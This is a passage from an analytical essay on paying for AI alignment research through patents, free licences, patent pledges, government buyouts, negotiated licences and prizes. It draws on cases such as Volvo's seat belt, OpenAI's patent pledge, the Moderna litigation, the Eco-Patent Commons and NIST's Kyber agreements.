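Volvo paid for the research itself and does not seem to have needed exclusive rights to justify the expense. One engineer's work for a year cost little compared with developing a car, and the belt strengthened a reputation for safety that Volvo could keep even after rivals copied the design. Volvo also kept paying for tests of the belt in the 1960s, when the results would help its competitors too. A large AI developer could be in the same position if it found a cheap technique that made its own models more attractive. A start-up with no other product to sell would be closer to SawStop's position.

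### How alignment techniques differ

Anyone can see how a car's seat belt works, and SawStop could buy a Reaxx, take it apart and compare it with its own patents. An AI developer usually can't inspect a rival's training method this way. Opening a patent on a training method might also achieve less than opening the seat belt patent did. Volvo's rivals could learn most of what they needed from the belt itself, but a developer that lets others use its training method may also have to share the data, settings and experience that make it work.

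Visible devices are also easier to regulate. The CPSC could push a probe into a saw blade and measure the cut, and count the injuries a rule might prevent. An alignment technique may be meant to stop a model from deceiving people in situations nobody has thought to test, so a regulator could not check as easily whether a developer had complied.

Table saws and their patents also last much longer than AI models. The CPSC estimated that the average small saw lasts 10 years and the average cabinet saw lasts 24. SawStop took about five years to go from invention to first sale, and still had many years to profit from its patents. An alignment technique that took five years to reach the market might be obsolete by then.

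A safety technique can spread faster through AI models than through saws. Someone who bought a saw without a brake in 2017 might still be using it in 2035, even if every new saw had a brake by then. AI developers replace their models far more often, so once an exclusive right ends, rivals can quickly put the technique into the models that most people use. Exclusivity would then do harm for a shorter time, though a single serious accident during that time could still outweigh everything the right had achieved.

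A saw brake usually protects the fingers of the person who buys it. The CPSC's estimate implies that its rule would have been worth more than $1,200 per saw sold, net of the higher price, at recent sales of up to a million saws a year. Yet most buyers chose saws without the brake. Some may have doubted that they would ever have an accident, and others may have been unable to afford the extra cost.

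Alignment techniques that mostly protect people other than the buyer would have to attract customers without even this personal benefit. The carmakers' case is the most similar to alignment in this respect, and California's regulators, rather than drivers, created the demand there.

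## Can a technique be patented, licensed freely and still pay its inventor?

Some companies patent an invention and then let everyone use it for free, as Volvo did with its seat belt. If AI developers did this with alignment techniques, anyone could use them. But the developer would give up the income that was supposed to pay for the research. It may still gain some protection from lawsuits or a better reputation, but these gains are usually small, and it could get most of them without patenting an alignment technique. An outside payer, such as a government, could replace the lost income.

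In the $40 million example, the research has a one in four chance of success, so a success has to bring in $160 million to make the project worth funding. If the developer lets everyone use the technique, it earns only $30 million from its six-month head start. The free licence would have to bring in the other $130 million some other way.

### What a free licence can still earn

Companies usually open their patents through a patent pledge, a public promise not to enforce them, or to enforce them only in stated cases. Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2018), in *Green Technology Diffusion*, explain that the owner keeps the patents and continues to pay the fees for them. Most pledges let the owner withdraw free access from a company that sues it for patent infringement.

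That exception gives the patents some value as a defence, because a rival that uses the technique has a reason not to sue. As an invented example, suppose a patent lowers the yearly chance of a $200 million lawsuit from 5% to 4%. That would save its owner $2 million a year on average, or $6 million over the three years the technique is useful, which is far less than $130 million.

A developer doesn't need alignment patents to deter lawsuits from rivals. It can countersue over any patent they infringe, and patents on visible product features, which make up most of OpenAI's, are easier to enforce. No patent deters a firm that makes no products and exists to sue others, because the developer has nothing to countersue over.

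A free licence may improve a developer's reputation, but so does publishing the technique without a patent, which is cheaper.

The developer may gain more if its technique becomes a shared standard. Other companies would then find flaws in it and build tools for it, and the developer could use their improvements. Contreras and colleagues cite evidence that a company's stock market value is higher when it builds on other firms' improvements to its inventions.

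Unlike someone who only publishes a technique, a patent owner can ask for something in return for its free use. In its *NIST Grant*, the security company ISARA promises not to enforce patents that are essential to an American encryption standard, but it excludes anyone who sues it or who won't make the same promise about their own patents. A developer could license an alignment technique on similar terms and get free use of its rivals' techniques, though this would be worth a lot only if the rivals had patented good ones.

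### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI first made a pledge covering all its patents on 11 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). The pledge is a single sentence in OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), and most of that sentence lists exceptions.

OpenAI promises to "only use our patents defensively". It does not define "defensively", but the natural meaning is that OpenAI will not sue first. It is less clear whether OpenAI could still ask a company to pay for a licence.

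The promise does not protect anyone who threatens or makes a claim against OpenAI, or starts a legal proceeding against it. The wording doesn't limit this to patent disputes, so a publisher that sued OpenAI over copyright might lose its protection. OpenAI also excludes anyone who helps others bring such a case. This stops a rival from keeping its protection while suing through another company, but it might also exclude a researcher who appears as an expert witness.

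The broadest exception is for those who "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) argues that this could include competing with OpenAI or criticising it. A company whose model makes things up might also be harming customers it shares with OpenAI. These are the widest possible readings, and a court might well decide that ordinary competition is not harm. But competitors can't count on that, and they have the most use for OpenAI's alignment techniques.

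The exception could also help with safety. If someone used a patented OpenAI technique in a tool for defrauding ChatGPT users, OpenAI would probably be free to sue. A narrower exception for fraud and similar abuse would allow such lawsuits without worrying competitors.

Lawyers disagree about what the pledge is for. Some told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI might be preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from firms that exist to enforce patents. MBHB considers it mainly public relations, because OpenAI had few patents to enforce. Ghosh says in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge* that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. The pledge therefore doesn't give others access to an alignment technique that OpenAI keeps secret.

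Other companies that develop AI have made pledges about software more generally. Contreras and colleagues report that Google and IBM have each promised not to enforce hundreds of patents against open-source software. Such a promise may do little to help a developer that keeps its code private. Google also started a network whose members agree not to transfer their patents to firms that exist to sue others. By late 2017, the network had 180 members with more than 180,000 patents. Members do not get free use of each other's inventions.

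### Can a company withdraw its pledge?

A developer may hesitate to build its training methods around a pledged technique if the owner can withdraw the pledge. OpenAI does not state how long its pledge will last. The best guide so far to how courts treat such pledges is an English case about vaccines.

In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". In March 2022, it said it would never enforce them against vaccines made for 92 low- and middle-income countries, but expected companies elsewhere to respect them. Later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, who replied that the promise protected them until the World Health Organization ended the international emergency in May 2023.

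In *Pfizer, Inc and BioNTech SE v Modernatx, Inc* (2024), the High Court of England and Wales gave each side part of what it wanted. Moderna argued that its promise not to enforce its patents never covered Pfizer and BioNTech, because they had started work before the promise and believed they were using their own technology. The judge disagreed, since Moderna had made the promise to anyone making vaccines against the pandemic. He reasoned that a patent is essentially a right to stop others, so a promise not to enforce one amounts to consent. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had a defence for the 17 months from October 2020 to March 2022.

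But the judge also held that Moderna could withdraw its consent at any time without notice, and that it had done so in March 2022. A contract might have prevented the withdrawal, but he found that Moderna had made no offer, and that Pfizer and BioNTech had not accepted one or given anything in return. The two companies conceded that they had not relied on the promise when they made their vaccine.

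Moderna had published its pledge with the standard warning American companies attach to forecasts, which describes them as neither promises nor guarantees. The judge took this to mean that Moderna could change its mind. In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, Contreras (2024) objects that the warning exists to protect companies from their shareholders and almost certainly played no part in Moderna's plans for the pledge. He fears the ruling will weaken pledges in many other industries.

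This is a fair criticism of how the judge read the promise, but the result might have been the same without the warning, because the judge also held that consent, in ordinary English, can be withdrawn. So OpenAI could probably withdraw its pledge in England, even though the pledge has no such warning.

A developer that relies on a pledge may be in a stronger position than Pfizer was. After hearing American experts, the judge concluded that US federal law lets an owner withdraw this kind of promise only until someone has materially changed position because of it. A developer that chose a pledged training method over a free alternative, and kept records of why, might meet that test. But American courts need not follow an English judge's view of their law.

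In *OpenAI's patent pledge*, Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025) examine OpenAI's promise in light of the Moderna case and conclude that its broad conditions and lack of a time limit make it harder to enforce and for others to rely on. MBHB argues that the promise would be no defence if OpenAI sued. The Moderna ruling suggests that it would be a defence in England, at least for anyone the exceptions don't cover and until OpenAI withdrew it.

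The judge pointed out that a company that needed certainty could have asked Moderna for a contract. A developer could likewise ask a patent owner for a contract before adopting an alignment technique covered by a pledge. Owners may prefer a pledge they can withdraw, because it lets them start charging once other companies depend on the technique. Other companies can foresee this, so the easier a pledge is to withdraw, the less it encourages them to use the technique.

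### The Eco-Patent Commons

IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony launched the Eco-Patent Commons in January 2008 to let anyone use certain environmental patents for free. Thirteen companies eventually pledged 248 patents covering 94 inventions, including ways to treat waste water, and they could not withdraw their pledges. A member could enforce its pledged patents only against those who used patents against it. This exception is much narrower than OpenAI's.

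Nobody recorded who used the inventions, so Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers counted how often later patents cited them. They matched the pledged patents with unpledged ones from the same patent offices, years and technical fields. If free access encouraged people to build on the pledged inventions, citations to the pledged patents should have risen relative to the matched ones. The first study, in 2013, was inconclusive because most of the patents had been in the commons for little more than three years.

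Their 2018 study with Jorge Contreras used citations up to 2016 and found no sign that the pledge had helped. In their preferred model, the pledged patents drew about 25% fewer citations than the matched ones before the pledge, and the gap did not change afterwards. Citations don't capture companies that use an invention without patenting anything, so the study may have missed some benefits of the commons. But the economists also questioned ten inventors whose patents cited pledged ones. All ten worked for companies in the commons, and none knew that the cited patent was part of it.

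One likely reason for the failure is that companies had little incentive to give away their best patents. For example, Xerox pledged an invention for cleaning contaminated soil after the patents on it had expired in four of five places, and the last one expired within a year and a half. By July 2017, 73 of the 90 inventions in the study no longer had an active original patent or application. In 29 cases, the owner had stopped paying the fees.

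People at the member companies blamed the way the commons worked. They could not tell whether anyone was using the inventions, so they struggled to justify spending more time on the commons. The website listed patents by company instead of by subject, and the companies offered no help with using the inventions. Nobody contributed a patent after 2011, and the commons closed in 2016, although the promises remain in force.

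A commons for alignment techniques could face the same problems. Along with the patent, developers would have to share the data and settings behind a training method, and perhaps lend out some of their researchers. This would add to the cost of a licence that already brings in no money.

### Free use in return for safe conduct

An inventor could also license a technique on condition that users behave responsibly, instead of asking for money. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak propose a licence for AI code and models that would require users to follow certain safety practices, which might include letting a safety organisation audit their systems.

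Vendrov and Kozak would spread safety conditions in the same way that the GNU General Public License (GPL) keeps software free. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code has to release the whole program on the same terms, so the condition spreads to every later program that includes the code. A committee of experts could decide who had broken the safety conditions, perhaps with the help of an automated test, and the owners could sue as a last resort.

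Cason Schmit, Meg Doerr and Jennifer Wagner made a similar proposal in *Science* in 2023. Their licences would spread like the GPL, and a trusted organisation would enforce the conditions using the methods of "patent trolls", firms that make money by suing companies for infringement. They argued that this could be much faster than passing new laws.

Courts in several countries have made large companies comply with the GPL, so such conditions can be enforced. But one reader of Vendrov and Kozak's essay objected that the biggest technology companies avoid GPL code and write their own. Vendrov replied that safety conditions would deter them less, because the GPL can force a company to give away its software, while most safety rules would only add some cost.

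The GPL also relies on copyright, which protects the code but not the method behind it. A patent would cover a rival's own version of the method, but the developer would have to get the patent and then find out what the rival was doing in private. Another reader doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into rules clear enough for a company's lawyer to tell whether the company was obeying them. Vendrov and Kozak admit that a licence would not deter governments beyond the reach of the courts.

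License conditions, such as a required audit, are particularly awkward for alignment techniques. A careless developer might refuse the audit and go without the technique, leaving its models less safe than if the license had no conditions. Conditions make more sense for a method that makes models cheaper or more capable, because developers want it badly enough to accept them.

*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, an online essay, proposes using patents to block dangerous methods. Someone who wanted to slow down AI would invent a method that makes models more powerful, patent it and refuse to let anyone use it. The essay's example is FlashAttention, a faster way of running part of a language model. If an activist had patented it, language models would have been slower and less profitable. A charity could also buy such patents from their inventors.

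The essay lists several weaknesses in its own plan. Developers could use the method in secret or in a country where the patent doesn't apply, and academics might be exempt. A reader added that the owner would need hundreds of millions of dollars for lawsuits before developers took the patent seriously. The reader also warned that leading developers might respond by patenting, and therefore publishing, methods they now keep secret. This persuaded the essay's author that the plan would not reduce the risk from AI.

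These proposals aim to change how developers behave, not to increase research spending. An owner that demands safe conduct instead of a royalty still has to fund the research, and an owner that blocks others from using a method gives up all income from it.

### Buying the patent at auction

For an inventor to earn money from a freely licensed patent, someone else has to replace the lost royalties. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposes that governments buy patents and let everyone use the inventions. Setting a fair price is hard because officials may not know what an invention is worth, so Kremer would hold an auction to find out.

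1. The inventor patents the invention and asks for an auction.
2. Other companies submit sealed bids for the patent.
3. The government uses the bids to estimate what the patent is worth to a private owner. It multiplies this by a fixed markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners, and makes an offer.
4. The inventor accepts the offer or keeps the patent.
5. If the inventor accepts, the government usually opens the invention to everyone. In a few cases, chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder for the second-highest bid.

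The random sales give companies a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth, because a company that bids too much may have to overpay for it and one that bids too little may miss a good purchase.

In the $40 million example, suppose the developer gets its patent 16 months after finding the technique, which leaves 20 months before the technique is obsolete. At $60 million a year, the patent is worth $100 million. Three companies bid $100 million, $90 million and $80 million. Kremer suggests basing the offer on the third-highest bid, so that one wild or dishonest bid can't distort it. If the top bid in past auctions was typically 1.25 times the third, the government estimates the value at $100 million. It then applies a markup of two and offers $200 million.

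A successful project now brings in $230 million, including $30 million from the head start. With a one in four chance of success, the project has an expected value of $57.5 million, so the developer funds the research. If the developer's only option were to keep the patent, the expected value would be $32.5 million and it would turn the project down. If the government resells one in ten of the patents it buys, a buyout like this costs it $191 million on average.

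The markup also helps when the inventor knows more than the bidders. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between $50 million and $150 million, with every value equally likely. Without a markup, a company that bid $100 million would get only patents whose owners knew they were worth less. Bids would fall to $50 million, and hardly anyone would sell. With a markup of two, companies can safely bid $100 million. The government then offers $200 million, which is more than any of these patents is worth to its owner, so every inventor sells.

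Kremer chose a markup of at least two because studies suggested that research returns about twice as much to society as to the company that pays for it. A markup of two may be far too low for alignment techniques that mainly protect outsiders. If customers would pay only $5 million a year for the technique, the patent would be worth about $8 million to a private owner. Doubling that would not fund the project, which would need a markup of about 19. The government could set a higher markup for such techniques, but it would then have to estimate the public benefit, the kind of judgement the auction was meant to avoid.

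Auctions would also work less well with few bidders, and only a handful of developers might want an alignment patent. Kremer worried most that inventors could bribe companies to bid high, which is easier when there are few companies to bribe. He thought buyouts best suited to drugs, because regulators' trials show bidders how well a drug works, but bidders would know much less about a new way of detecting deception. Whenever the government resold the patent, every other developer, including the inventor, would need the buyer's permission to use the technique.

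Governments have bought patents before, though without auctions. In 1839, France bought Louis Daguerre's method of photography in return for pensions of 6,000 francs a year for him and 4,000 for his partner. France made the method free to use everywhere except England, and within months publishers had translated Daguerre's manual into a dozen languages. Kremer notes that photographers may have chosen the method because it was free and not because it was the best. If a government bought an alignment technique and made it free, that technique could likewise crowd out a better one that was still under patent.

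Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, had more trouble getting paid. South Carolina agreed in 1802 to buy the rights to his machine for $50,000. A year later it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had him arrested. It reversed its decision in 1804. A developer that spends $40 million in the hope of a buyout has to trust that the government will still pay once the technique exists.

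### Paying for a shared standard

A government can also negotiate with a patent's owner directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this for Kyber, an encryption method designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. NIST chose Kyber as a standard in July 2022, but companies might have hesitated to use it because others held patents that seemed to cover parts of it.

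NIST therefore signed one agreement with an American patent owner and another with the French research agency CNRS and the University of Limoges. Under the terms NIST published, anyone can use the patents for free to implement the standard. The licences are irrevocable contracts, so users do not face the uncertainty that Moderna's promise created. CNRS expected the French agreement to help companies adopt the standard quickly and widely.

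NIST's published terms mention a payment to the American owner, although they do not give the amount. Its licence covers only the standard exactly as NIST publishes it, so the owner can still sue over modified versions. That restriction suits encryption, where everyone has to use the same method for their systems to work together, but it would suit alignment badly because developers usually have to adapt a training method to their own models.

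The Kyber agreements show how to spread an invention, but they are weak evidence that such payments encourage research, because the French researchers applied for their patents in 2010, six years before NIST asked for proposals for the new standards. A patent owner can also demand more money if the government negotiates after settling on a method that needs the patent. A government may not find every relevant patent either. In May 2022, another researcher, Yunlei Zhao, said that his patents covered Kyber too, though he wanted credit rather than money.

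### Prizes for safety breakthroughs

A large prize, like those proposed in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, could pay for the research without a patent. The funder announces a goal and a reward, and the winner has to publish its method.

In the $40 million example, a prize of $130 million would be just enough if the developer had no competition for it. If customers would pay only $5 million a year for the technique, the prize would have to rise only to $157.5 million, whereas the markup for a buyout would rise from 1.3 to about 19. Prizes are therefore much better suited to techniques that mainly protect people who are not customers. If several developers were likely to compete, the prize would have to be larger, because each would have a smaller chance of winning.

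Whoever funds a prize has to describe the goal before anyone has reached it. A prize for detecting deception might specify a set of deceptive models that the winning method must catch. Developers would then design methods for those models, and the winner might miss a kind of deception that nobody had thought to include. Kremer adds that governments often cannot foresee an invention at all, so they can't offer a prize for it.

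A payer that leaves the goal vague can more easily refuse to pay. In the eighteenth century, the British government offered £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea, and the inventor of the marine chronometer struggled to claim the money. Some historians are more sympathetic to the officials, who had to decide whether he had met the conditions.

### Who sets the price and who bears the risk?

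The table compares these arrangements, with an ordinary research grant for contrast.

| Arrangement | Who sets the price | Who bears the cost if the research fails |
|---|---|---|
| Free licence with no outside payer | Nobody, as there is no payment | The developer |
| Patent buyout | The bidders, through their bids, and the payer, through the markup | The developer |
| Negotiated licence, as for Kyber | The payer and the patent owner | Whoever funded the research, before the negotiation |
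| Prize | The payer, in advance | Every developer that tries and does not win |
| Grant | The payer, usually from the expected cost | The payer |

Buyouts and prizes reward only success, so the public does not pay for failed projects and researchers have a stronger incentive than they would with a grant. But a start-up would still need investors to fund the work. Investors might do so for a clearly defined prize from a payer they trust, but they would be less willing to fund exploratory research that might produce nothing a government could buy. Grants suit exploratory research better, and the insurers' joint venture, in which developers would share research costs in advance, might too.

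The payer takes a different risk, because it may pay for a technique that later turns out not to work. A technique can pass every test at the time of the award and fail on more capable models two years later. The payer could hold back part of the money until outside researchers have tested the technique on newer models. But developers would then value the reward less and need a larger one, especially if they doubted the payer would keep its word.
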